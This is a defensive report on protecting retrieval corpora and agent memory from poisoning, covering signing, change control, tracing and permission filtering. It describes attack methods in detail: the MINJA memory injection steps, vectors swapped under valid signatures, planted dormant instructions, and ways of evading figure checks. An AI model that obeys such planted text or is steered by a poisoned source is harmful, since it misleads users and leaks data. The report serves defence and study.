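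Sampling can reveal false alarms quickly but not misses. If a reviewer reads 300 of the 941,000 unflagged files and finds nothing confidential, they can be about 95% sure that less than 1% of the unflagged files are confidential, but that could still leave more than 9,000 missed files. A better test is to give the tool several hundred files that staff already know are confidential and count how many it flags.

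Automatic labelling is much less suited to grading trust than secrecy. Software can recognize a bank account number or a medical term in the text, but a forged returns policy that says 90 days looks just like a real one that says 30. The trust grade has to be based on who wrote the document and who could have changed it since.

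## Recording and verifying where documents come from

To grade documents for trust, the organization needs a record of their origin, made at the time, that an intruder cannot later change without being detected. This record is usually an attestation, a signed statement that links a document's content to its source and date.

### From a file to a chunk

When the ingestion program receives the shop's returns policy, it extracts and cleans the text, then runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to write a different text with the same one. The program hashes the extracted text because that is what the model reads, and cleans it first so that a stray space doesn't change the fingerprint. The original file is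 worth hashing too, so that an investigator can repeat the extraction on a verified copy and look for hidden text.

The program then writes a short record containing the fingerprint, the source, the author, the approver and the date. Because anyone could have typed this record, the head of policy signs it with a private key, a secret number that only she should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under the NSA guidance, the person who makes each revision should sign it.

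When the file reaches the retrieval system, the program recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against a list of accepted keys. The list should specify which kinds of documents each key may sign. A laptop supplier's key can be accepted for product specifications, but if it were also accepted for the returns policy, an attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could change the shop's refunds.

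The record then has to stay with the text when it is split into chunks for the index, because a chunk's fingerprint doesn't match its file's. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, addresses a similar problem for AI models, which consist of many files. It recommends listing the fingerprints of all the files in a manifest and signing the manifest once. A manifest of chunks would let the shop check any retrieved chunk without fetching the rest of the file.

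| Step | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the cleaned text | The text matches the fingerprint | Someone replaces both together |
| Record source and date | Nothing until someone signs it | The record is false |
| Sign the record | Someone with the key approved this exact record | A thief or a dishonest employee used the key |
| Verify at ingestion | Nobody changed the text between signing and the check | Someone changes the index afterwards |
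| Carry the record to each chunk | This chunk came from that signed document | The chunk's vector does not match its text |

The vector in the last row needs a separate check. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a publisher that distributes text chunks and their vectors under one signature. An attacker inside the publisher's build process can leave a chunk's text unchanged but replace its vector, so that the retriever fetches the chunk for unrelated questions. Every signature is still valid, and a person who reads the text finds nothing wrong. In one experiment, the attacker added an editorial note that passed review but would never have reached the prompt with the correct vector for its text.

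An organization can check a supplier's vectors by recomputing them from the text, with the same embedding model and settings, and comparing the results. Having done this, it may as well keep its own vectors and discard the supplier's. Signing vectors is still unusual. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), which proposes a way to do it, describes embeddings as currently having "no provenance story at all". One obstacle to signing is that software has to write the same list of decimal numbers as exactly the same bytes every time, or the fingerprints will not match.

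None of these steps proves that a document is true. If the head of policy types 90 instead of 30 and signs the document, every later check will still pass.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this limit. It says a signature attributes a claim to somebody. The reader decides whether to trust that person, checks the signature, and trusts them less in future if the claim turns out to be false. This is more useful after an incident than before one, because the shop can then find everything else the same key signed. It also assumes that nobody has stolen the key. The coalition cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of that danger and describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging standard.

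### RAGShield as a worked example

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) builds these steps into a retrieval system meant for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. In the first version, from April 2026, the system refuses documents without a valid attestation, sorts sources into five tiers of trust, and ranks retrieved text by trust as well as similarity. It also compares a new document's claims with those in other sources.

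A simple rule for ranking by trust blends the two scores:

rank(*q*, *d*) = (1 − *λ*) · score(*q*, *d*) + *λ* · trust(*d*)

Suppose the real returns policy scores 0.7 for similarity and 1.0 for trust, and a forged ticket that echoes the customer's wording scores 0.9 and 0.2. The two tie when *λ* is 0.2, and the real policy ranks first at any higher value. But at 0.5, a trusted page on another subject with a similarity of only 0.3 also outranks the ticket (0.65 to 0.55), and it would outrank a genuine ticket with the same scores that an employee was looking for. Ranking also changes only the order of the results, so if the system retrieves five chunks and the corpus holds one good document on the subject, the forgery may still come second and reach the model.

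A trust score based on verified keys is safer than one based on any part of a document's description of itself. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals an organization could use, but an attacker can invent both, as *ToxicRAG* did with its made-up endorsements.

Patil tested the defence against outsiders without a valid key, insiders with one, adaptive attackers who knew how the defence worked, and insiders who replaced an existing document instead of adding one. Provenance checks alone stopped the outsiders but let through 8% of attacks by insiders who added documents and 11% of adaptive attacks. Adding the content checks stopped all of these attacks, but replacing an existing document still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

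The 8% should not reassure anyone worried about insiders, because Patil proves in a later version that a signature check gives no protection against an insider with a valid key. The insider can change a number, sign the result and pass the check. The 8% therefore presumably reflects how often such documents changed an answer in this particular test, not how often they passed the signature check. In-place edits are harder still to defend against, because the forged text inherits the standing of the document it replaces. The remedy is to control changes to documents.

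The first version is weak evidence about how a real system would perform. The corpus had 500 passages, the signatures and rival defences were simulated, and one person designed the system, the attacks and the scoring. Content checks alone reduced the success rate of every attack in the component comparison to 0%, so the test does not show that signatures added anything. Signatures may still be worth having, since content checks tend to fail once an attacker studies them.

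An attacker cannot get past a signature check by changing a document's title, but similar changes defeated the checks in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Its three layers of checks cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. In a second test, the attacker stopped copying the question into each planted document and added a plausible title. All 500 documents tested passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% for a system with no defence.

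### Checking the numbers inside a signed document

Patil's later version focuses on insiders who alter a single figure. Such a change barely affects a passage's vector. When a US tax deduction was raised from $22,500 to $72,500, the old and new passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A filter that looks for unusual vectors caught at most 3 of 174 altered passages, even at its most sensitive setting.

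The system instead extracts each figure, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the same figure in other documents. It also flags changes at odd times of year, since tax amounts normally change on a published schedule. In a test on 2,742 passages from the Internal Revenue Service, this time with real signatures, it detected all 430 attacks, while the vector filter missed 82% of them.

That result is less impressive than it looks. Patil generated the attacks from the 86 figures, out of 199 in the registry, that appeared in at least two passages, so the system could cross-check every altered figure. This check would not work for a shop that keeps its returns period in one master file, because there is no second copy to compare. The test for false alarms used 100 passages with no government figures, so the comparison never ran and could not have produced a false alarm.

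Patil also tried to evade the system, and 43 of 139 attempts worked. Writing "$15.5K", spelling the number out, or giving it as a percentage of last year's amount defeated the extraction every time. Patil argues that such wording also makes it harder for the answering model to repeat the false figure. That may be true of the 1.1-billion-parameter model in the end-to-end test, but a current model can easily read "$15.5K".

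Recording and verifying where documents come from adds very little processing time. Patil estimates about 7 milliseconds per document at ingestion, or 12 minutes for 100,000 documents, plus 8 milliseconds per question. Nearly all of that time goes to checking figures. Staff time is the larger burden, because people must approve documents, look after keys, and decide what to do with files that arrive unsigned.

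### Does the unattested share limit the damage?

Few organizations can attest everything, so it matters what they gain by attesting most of it. Patil's first version claims a reassuring bound. If *u* is the share of the corpus without a valid attestation, then

attack success rate ≤ *u* × (success rate with no defence)

If 5% of documents were unattested and an attack normally succeeded 90% of the time, the attack could succeed at most 4.5% of the time. An organization that believed this could stop after attesting 95% of its documents and accept the remaining risk.

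The bound would hold if the attacker had one document and chance decided whether it arrived through an attested source. Attackers can choose, though. Let *w* be each source's share of the corpus and *s* the success rate of an attack through that source. The bound treats the overall success rate as an average weighted by size, but an attacker who knows the system gets the best available rate:

average: *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

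attacker's choice: max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

If the shop attests its manual, wiki and vendor feed but accepts customer tickets without attestation, an attacker can get malicious text into the corpus by submitting a ticket. This is true whether tickets make up half the corpus or a thousandth of it.

The bound fails even for an attacker who cannot choose, if the attacker has several documents to plant. Suppose an attacker sends five planted texts and each independently has a 10% chance of arriving through an unattested source. The chance that at least one gets in is 41%. PoisonedRAG's appendix reports success rates for Natural Questions that range from 48% with one planted text to 100% with five. If the system retrieves every planted text that gets in, weighting these rates by the probability of each number getting in gives an overall success rate of 22%. The bound allows at most 10%, which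 is too low because one planted text alone succeeds about half as often as all five together.

Patil's results may show the same problem. When 10% of the corpus was already poisoned, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time. If those documents count as the unattested share, the success rate under the bound should be at most 10%, even for an attack that always succeeds without a defence. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so this objection is weaker than the arithmetic one.

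The bound can be far too low for a large corpus. Mohanty and colleagues attacked 100 questions in a corpus of 2,681,468 passages, planting five texts for each question. If every original passage had an attestation, the 500 planted texts had none, and the system ignored attestations when retrieving, the unattested share would be 0.019% and the bound would limit attack success to about 0.015%. The measured success rate with no defence was 79%, more than 5,000 times higher.

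Attacks on the three-layer system succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, and 42% when two were. On one corpus, Mohanty and colleagues found that their defence held only until planted texts made up about a fifth of what the system retrieved, a limit reached by one planted text in five. They had expected the limit to be half.

### What partial coverage can do

Attesting only part of a corpus is still useful if the system answers certain questions only from attested documents. Suppose one shop has attested 99% of its corpus but lets its assistant answer from any of it. Another has attested only 1%, including the returns policy, but its assistant answers refund questions only from that 1%. An outsider who submits a ticket has a good chance of changing a refund answer at the first shop and almost none at the second.

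An organization should therefore start by attesting the documents behind the answers and actions where a mistake would do the most harm, then keep unattested text out of the prompt when the assistant deals with those subjects. Unattested text can stay available for other work with a low trust grade. The share of important questions for which every retrieved chunk has a valid attestation is a better measure of progress than the share of the corpus that is attested. The operator can estimate it by asking the assistant a hundred such questions and checking the retrieved chunks.

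Signing the whole existing corpus at once to raise coverage would be a mistake. A signature made today proves only that a document was in the corpus today, so anything an attacker planted last year would get a valid attestation too. For old documents, the shop could record "origin unknown" and keep the grade low until a named owner has read the text. Reading every old file would take years, but reading the few dozen used in refund decisions might take a week.

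### C2PA and its use for text

An organization can use Content Credentials instead of inventing its own record format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes this open standard for signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited. The standard first covered photographs, video and audio. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added plain text documents.

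C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. That figure counts organizations, including makers of cameras and editing software, so it doesn't measure how many documents carry a credential. Text support is so new that probably very few of the reports, web pages and emails in a company's corpus have one.

Plain text is also harder to label than a photograph, because a text file has no room for data besides its characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* solves this by adding the provenance record to the end of the text as invisible characters. A careful ingestion program strips invisible characters because attackers use them to hide instructions, but this also destroys the record. The program should verify the record on the raw file, clean the text, and then issue the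 organization's own attestation for the cleaned text. C2PA also allows records to be stored separately from the text, which avoids the problem if the link between them survives copying.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification should establish whether a provenance record belongs to a file and is free from tampering, without judging whether the provenance is good or bad, so the organization still has to assign the trust grade.

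### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its software. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have supported AI bills of materials since April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the work of extending SPDX.

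A format does not settle what to put in it. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, call practice "nascent" and find no broad agreement on the minimum contents. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have proposed 48 fields, none of them mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson sort the fields for datasets by how practical they are today:

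| Practical now | Still difficult |
|---|---|
| Name, version or date, and location | Original sources of the data |
| Fingerprint or other integrity check | Earlier datasets it came from |
| Sensitivity and licence | Country of origin |
| Direct supplier and original creator | History of cleaning and filtering |

The difficult column contains most of what an investigator would need to trace a poisoned document. Developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training sources as trade secrets, so those entries will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording each gap as a known unknown. The practical list has a field for sensitivity, which corresponds to a secrecy grade, but no field for a trust grade.

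Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the adoption of AI bills of materials. BizTech (2026) reports that the rate is yet to be determined, though Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally. The research firm Gartner put adoption of ordinary software bills of materials at 56% of large enterprises in 2025.

Software bills of materials (SBOMs) are a useful comparison because they have had several more years to spread. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organizations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Of these, 44% were running pilots or limited programmes, 25% had adopted SBOMs broadly, and 9% had a mature, automated process. These figures probably overstate use elsewhere, because more than 80% of the respondents are companies directly affected by a new EU law that will require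 SBOMs from December 2027. Even in this group, 62% named completeness as a barrier, and companies that struggle to list their software components are unlikely to find it easier to list the sources of a dataset.

A buyer can act before there is a standard. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a lighter requirement, that a supplier must know what is in its product and be able to answer questions about it. The shop could put this requirement in its next contract for a product feed.

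### Signed models and signed datasets

Signing is most established for finished models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chipmaker has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, says the specification is also part of Kaggle, Google's model hub. The signature proves that nobody has altered the model since the publisher signed it, but the signed file can still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

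Datasets are further behind, with little sign of routine use so far. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, showed how the same specification could cover datasets, so that a company could find out which of its models were trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. The Coalition for Secure AI says the method will apply to datasets once the software is in place.

Plain fingerprints would help protect datasets that are lists of web addresses. The NSA guidance estimates that an attacker can poison some of these datasets by buying expired domains for a total of $60 to $1,000. If the publisher includes a fingerprint for each item, anyone who downloads the items later can discard those that have changed. Fingerprints can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no earlier approved copy to compare it with. Judging what a public dataset originally contained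 requires an audit.

Programmers' habits suggest how signing might spread. They have long been able to sign commits, the recorded changes to a program's source code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found them on 33% of a sample of about 869,000. But GitHub automatically signs changes made through its website, and the rate fell to 9.7% once the study excluded those changes and changes made by bots. About 87% of the correctly signed commits in the sample came from the website or from bots.

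Few programmers sign their work when asked to, and employees may be no more likely to sign their documents. An organization would do better to have its document system sign a page when the owner presses "approve". The signature then proves that somebody approved the page through the owner's account, so securing that account is as important as securing the signing key.

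## Controlling changes to the corpus and reversing bad ones

Signatures don't stop someone from approving a bad document, so an organization also has to decide who may change the corpus and have a way to undo changes that turn out to be wrong or malicious.

### Listing the ways in

The inventory already shows who can write to each source. The next step is to list every path by which text enters, and to give each path an owner who decides what may come through it. For the shop, the list might look like this, with illustrative delays:

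| Way in | Owner | Rule | Delay before the assistant can use the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the policy manual | Head of policy | Review | Up to a working day |
| Edits to the staff wiki | The team behind each page | Open | Minutes |
| Folder synchronized with a supplier | Buying manager | Open for specifications, review for prices | Minutes, or up to a working day |
| Customer tickets and emails | Head of customer service | Quarantine | None for that customer's case, indefinite for anything else |
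| Outside files that staff upload | The uploader's manager | Quarantine, then review | One to three days |
| Notes that an agent saves | Whoever runs the agent | Quarantine, then review | None within the session, about a week for later ones |

Old permissions are easy to miss. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), part of a Taiwanese blog series on AI security, gives examples such as outside collaborators who can edit an official policy, or a crawled website that changed hands but kept its high trust score. Administrators may also be able to write to the index directly. Letting only the ingestion program's account do that is safer, because every change then goes through the same checks.

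### Open writing, review and quarantine

With open writing, new text becomes searchable the next time the ingestion program runs. Staff can correct mistakes within minutes, and every accurate page they add competes with any forgery on the same subject. But an attacker with one stolen password can change an answer. Open writing suits sources with a medium or low trust grade, where nothing important depends on a single page.

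Review means that a person reads each change before the program indexes it. If staff make 60 wiki edits a day and each takes four minutes to check, review takes four hours a day. If the reviewer clears the queue once a day, the average edit waits half a day. A reviewer with too long a queue will probably start approving edits unread, so it makes sense to review only the sources behind answers where a mistake would do serious harm. Software could also send a change for review only if it alters a number, a date or a payment detail, though an attacker might evade this filter by spelling the number out, as happened in Patil's tests.

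Quarantined text sits in a separate index that the assistant can search only for a stated purpose. For example, an agent handling a customer's complaint can read that customer's ticket, but the ticket cannot influence anyone else's answer. This works well for large volumes of text from strangers, but it also hides useful information. If 30 customers report the same battery fault, the assistant won't mention it until an employee writes it up.

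### Pinned versions and a second person

Many systems index the latest version of a file, whoever wrote it. With version pinning, the system uses one version, identified by its fingerprint, until the owner chooses another. Edits to the shared file don't affect answers until the owner moves the pin, and the owner can undo a bad update by moving it back. If the owner forgets to update the pin, the assistant may keep quoting last year's policy. An expiry date on each pin at least produces a reminder.

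Requiring a separate approver prevents authors from publishing their own changes. This is the main protection against edits to existing documents, which Patil's combined checks did not fully stop. The software should refuse an approval from the author's account and cancel an approval if the text changes afterwards. It should also show the approver the old and new extracted text side by side, because one changed number is easy to miss in a long document and a browser may not display hidden text.

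Requiring approval from two accounts gives less protection than it seems to if one phishing email can fool both people, or if one administrator can reset both passwords. A second AI agent is a doubtful approver because the text that fooled the first may also fool the second. Small organizations may not have two people who understand a subject, so they could require two approvers only for the few documents that control payments.

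### Memory that an agent writes itself

An agent's memory is a corpus too, and the agent writes most of it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which this happens:

- The agent reads an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and it judges that a passage qualifies.
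- It summarizes a long conversation to make room, and the summary goes into memory.
- It finishes a task and writes up the steps as a procedure to reuse.

An attacker can exploit all four with a web page or email that the agent reads, and some companies already plant recommendations this way. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says this is worse than ordinary prompt injection because the effect of an injection usually ends with the conversation, while an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later.

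Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the planted text reached memory and whether it then affected a later session:

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text reached memory | 34% | 67% |
| Text in memory affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both, averaged over the types of attack | 5% | 43% |

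The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack. HERMES saves text more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Both agents used the same model, so memory design seems to account for most of the difference. Much of the planted text was labeled as untrusted outside data, and an agent in ordinary use might not see such a label.

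Filters built to catch prompt injection helped only partly. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained a command or obvious repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records.

### Poisoning memory through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out without planting a document. The target is an agent that saves its past work in a memory shared by all users and looks up similar cases when a new question arrives.

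Suppose an attacker wants an agent that retrieves hospital records to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks for A's prescription and adds that A's data is now saved under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, fetches B's prescription, and saves the whole exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, and the agent supplies the missing part because it copies its saved examples. Eventually, its memory holds exchanges in which a normal question about A leads to B's data. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves those exchanges and makes the same mistake.

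Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's questions planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the wrong reasoning. The attack's success rate ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for a shopping agent.

These memories started nearly empty. The hospital agent had four records, and the test added 15 attack questions and 50 harmless ones, so more than a fifth of its memory was malicious. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on the weaker hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on the other two datasets. The models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also old.

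The attack depends on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate memory, an attacker would have to take over the victim's account, which is much harder than asking questions. Screening the questions was less reliable. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag risky questions, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions on the weaker hospital dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

### Checking memories before and after storage

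Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table shows how often a poisoned memory produced the attacker's result:

| Planted memory | Example | No defence | Consistency check before storing | Three defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false record | The company's server has moved to the attacker's address | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| Several harmless-looking records | Separate remarks that add up to the same claim | 52% | 23% | 12% |
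| A dormant instruction | Copy the month-end report to an outside address | 77% | 28% | 14% |

The check before storing works best when one record contains the whole lie. It cannot easily catch a set of remarks that are each plausible, or an instruction that looks like an office routine. The combined defences also checked records when the agent retrieved them, and reduced accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point. With no defence, GPT-5 had the highest rate of the ten models, at 67%, so newer models were not clearly safer.

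*Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) compared four such defences and found that all did worse as an attacker's planted records made up more of what the agent retrieved.

Dash and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may store, keeping outside text separate from the user's own instructions, recording where each memory came from, and checking memories after storage as well as before. The record of origin has to survive summarizing. An agent might read an email claiming that the returns period is now 90 days and save only "the returns period is 90 days". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) studies memories that have lost their source in this way and so may seem to carry an authority they never had. *MemLineage* (2026) traces the idea of having the agent sign its own notes to an earlier paper on memory attacks. A signature would show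 that nobody else had written the note, but it would not help if somebody had deceived the agent into writing it.

Checking memory seems to add little overhead. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on harmless conversations and found that they used at most 4.5% more tokens, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the experiment used one small model and five conversations, and it could have missed a loss of a few points. The filter that judged memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. A defence that rejected everything except the user's own words appeared to do no harm, but only because the conversations contained no outside text. An agent that has to remember what suppliers say in emails would lose a lot of necessary information under that rule.

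### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some bad text will get into the corpus, and often the first sign is a complaint about an answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method that starts from the question and the reported wrong answer. It retrieves the top five passages and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer. It removes the passages that would, retrieves again, and stops once it has found five that wouldn't. With five planted texts, the language model makes about ten judgements.

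In tests on three attacks and three question sets, the tracing method classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts, or 4.7% when the attacker knew the method and tried to disguise the texts. It cannot trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because no particular answer links the passages.

RAGForensics relies heavily on honest complaints. Its instructions tell the model to ignore whether the reported answer is true. If somebody reported the correct answer, "30 days", as an error, the method would probably flag the real returns policy and remove it. Its check for false alarms would then support the false complaint, because it treats a complaint as genuine if the answer changes after the removal. An operator should therefore use the result as a list of suspect documents for a person to check.

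Deleting a whole passage may also discard good text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It hides one retrieved chunk at a time and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer disappears. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the most suspicious chunk, and finally halves the remaining phrase until only a few words are left. A shortcut that hides the wrong answer itself often ends the search after one extra run of the model. Otherwise the search can take a few dozen runs, and it may repeat up to three times.

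Cui and Liu scored the overlap between the words the method picked and the words the attacker had planted, where 100% is a perfect match. Averages for the five attacks ranged from 84% to 97% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 94% on MS-MARCO. These scores cover only cases where the wrong answer matched a planted one. On MS-MARCO, most models also gave many answers that matched no planted text, which leaves the method little to trace. The method also needs a log of the exact prompt behind each answer, and that log should have the same security classification as the documents it quotes.

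*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which does not depend on a complaint because it runs before the model answers. It measures which words in the retrieved passages most affect the model's output and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in several passages.

| Method | Starts from | Result | Cost per question |
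|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A reported wrong answer | At least 97% of passages classified correctly | 5 to 17 seconds in a later test by Chen and colleagues |
| RAGCharacter | A wrong answer and its logged prompt | 67% to 97% overlap with the planted words | One extra run of the model, or dozens |
| TRACE | The retrieved passages | 88% of attacks detected, with 13% false alarms | 1 to 9 seconds |

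At 10,000 harmless questions a day, TRACE's 13% false alarm rate would produce 1,300 false alerts. Honest documents that agree with each other can also trigger it, and in a small test of such cases the rate rose to 39%. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models. Because it looks for repetition, it would probably miss a single planted document. It is better suited to screening a few important questions than to monitoring all of them.

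All three methods examine one question at a time. If an attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions, tracing one complaint would find five of the 500. To find the rest, an investigator can use the provenance record to check everything else from the same account, supplier or batch.

### Removing everything made from the document

Deleting a source file leaves its chunks in the index, where the system can still retrieve them. Eric demonstrated this with a refund policy. Version 1 allowed refunds within 30 days. An outside editor's version 2 extended this to 180 days, and the ingestion program indexed it without review. Eric then revoked version 2 and asked the system about refunds five times. It retrieved the revoked version every time, and stopped only after the index was rebuilt.

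The experiment is tiny, and its five questions amount to a single test, because the search always returned the same result and only the model's wording could vary. But the result follows directly from how such systems work, so there is little reason to doubt it. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long revoked documents remain in companies' real systems. An operator can measure this by revoking a harmless test document and timing how long the assistant keeps finding it. Eric points out that a failed rebuild, a blocked queue or a slow cache can cause the same problem without an attacker.

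The evidence that complete removal works is better. Gao and colleagues took cases where a poisoned memory had changed the answer, removed the planted records from what the agent retrieved, and ran the question again. The answer returned to normal in 96% of cases with one false record, 89% with a lie split across several records, and 92% with a dormant instruction. However, investigators often won't know exactly which records to remove, as the researchers did.

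A reasonable order of work is:

1. Save a copy of the bad document outside the corpus as evidence, then block it in the retriever so that the assistant stops using it at once.
2. Build a clean index beside the old one, and switch over when it is complete.
3. Clear cached answers, and delete any summaries and agent notes made from the document.
4. Restart running agents. HERMES, for example, copies its memory into the prompt when a session starts, so a session that is already open would keep the deleted text.
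5. Ask the original question in several wordings, and check the retrieved chunks on every copy of the index.
6. Mark the affected backups, so that nobody restores the document later.

The third step depends on the inventory's links between originals and copies. Without them, the organization has to restore the whole index from a snapshot taken before the attack, which also discards every good change made since. If a forged policy went in on March 3 and somebody noticed on March 24, three weeks of work would be lost. Restoring the index is possible only if the organization keeps snapshots for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. The logs can also be used to find the customers who received the wrong answer.

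### Removing poison from a trained model

Poisoned examples can't be deleted from a trained model the way an entry can be deleted from a retrieval corpus. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without them, assuming the developer can identify them all. For a fine-tuned model, this means returning to the base model and repeating the fine-tuning on a cleaned dataset, which may take only hours if the organization kept the base model and the data. For a model trained from scratch, such as *Olmo 3*, it means repeating pretraining and every later stage.

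Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model may not avoid much of that work. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training text, the first appears on average after 0.4% of it. A developer who wanted a copy from before the first one would have to redo almost all of the training.

Further training on clean data takes less compute but is unreliable. In the pretraining experiments, it weakened the German-language backdoor and the brand bias but did not remove the strongest agent backdoor.

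Machine unlearning is meant to adjust a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even with a fairly generous computing budget. Newer methods may do better, but the developer would still have to know which examples were poisoned, and could not easily test whether a backdoor was gone without knowing its trigger.

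A company that buys its model usually can't do any of this itself and has to switch to another version or supplier. It can still choose what goes into its own fine-tuning data. A returns policy that might be wrong, or that will change next year, is much easier to remove from an index than from a model's weights.

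## Limiting what each user and agent can retrieve

Reviewing, reversing and deleting changes protects the content of the corpus, while separate controls limit who can receive it. Giving the payroll file a secrecy grade does not keep it confidential if the shop's assistant will quote it to anyone who asks.

### Why one powerful account exposes every document

The ingestion program has to open every file it indexes, so administrators tend to give it an account that can read the whole file store. The index then holds a copy of everything, and the search service reads it under its own account. If the program copied the text without the access permissions, the service cannot restrict the payroll file's contents to the two people allowed to open it. When a warehouse worker asks what the managers earn, the service returns the best-matching chunks, which come from the payroll file.

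Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe this as a gap between relevance and authorization. A safe search gives document *d* to user *u* only if

score(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and permitted(*u*, *d*)

where *θ* is the lowest score worth returning. An ordinary retriever tests only the first condition. Arceo and Narsing invented three departments with 100 documents each and asked 300 questions aimed at another department's files. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with the check none did. Both results follow almost directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked. They also tried 90 questions that contained prompt injections, such as a user posing as someone with more authority. The unfiltered search returned forbidden text for 62% to 80% of them and the filtered search for none, because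 no wording could change what the index released.

Filtering the model's answers is a much weaker control. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an output filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could adapt over three questions still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one small model. It is safer to check before the model reads anything. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a fixed gate at that point that never reads the request, so persuasive wording cannot change its decision.

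### Four ways to check permissions

| Method | Speed | Result quality | When a permission change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | Adds a few milliseconds | Good, if the index supports it | When the program next updates the index |
| Filter after the search | Adds a few milliseconds, or more if the search must fetch extra chunks | Poor for people who may read little | At once, if the filter consults the current permissions |
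| Keep an index for each role | Fastest | Good | When the software has updated every affected index |
| Ask the source system live | Probably slowest | As for filtering after the search | At once |

If the ingestion program copies each file's permissions onto its chunks, the index can filter during the search and consider only the chunks that the user may read. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, this filtering added 5.5 milliseconds, or 1.9% of the search time. Confirming the user's identity and looking up the rules brought the total delay to about 19 milliseconds, which nobody would notice when the model takes several seconds to answer.

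Copied permissions go out of date. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured a comparable delay for document edits. When a program checked the source every two seconds, edits reached the index after 0.9 seconds on average and two seconds at most. The average delay is about half the interval between checks, so if permissions were copied once a night, changes to them would take effect about 12 hours late on average. An employee who moved from payroll to sales in the morning could still search the payroll files for the rest of the day.

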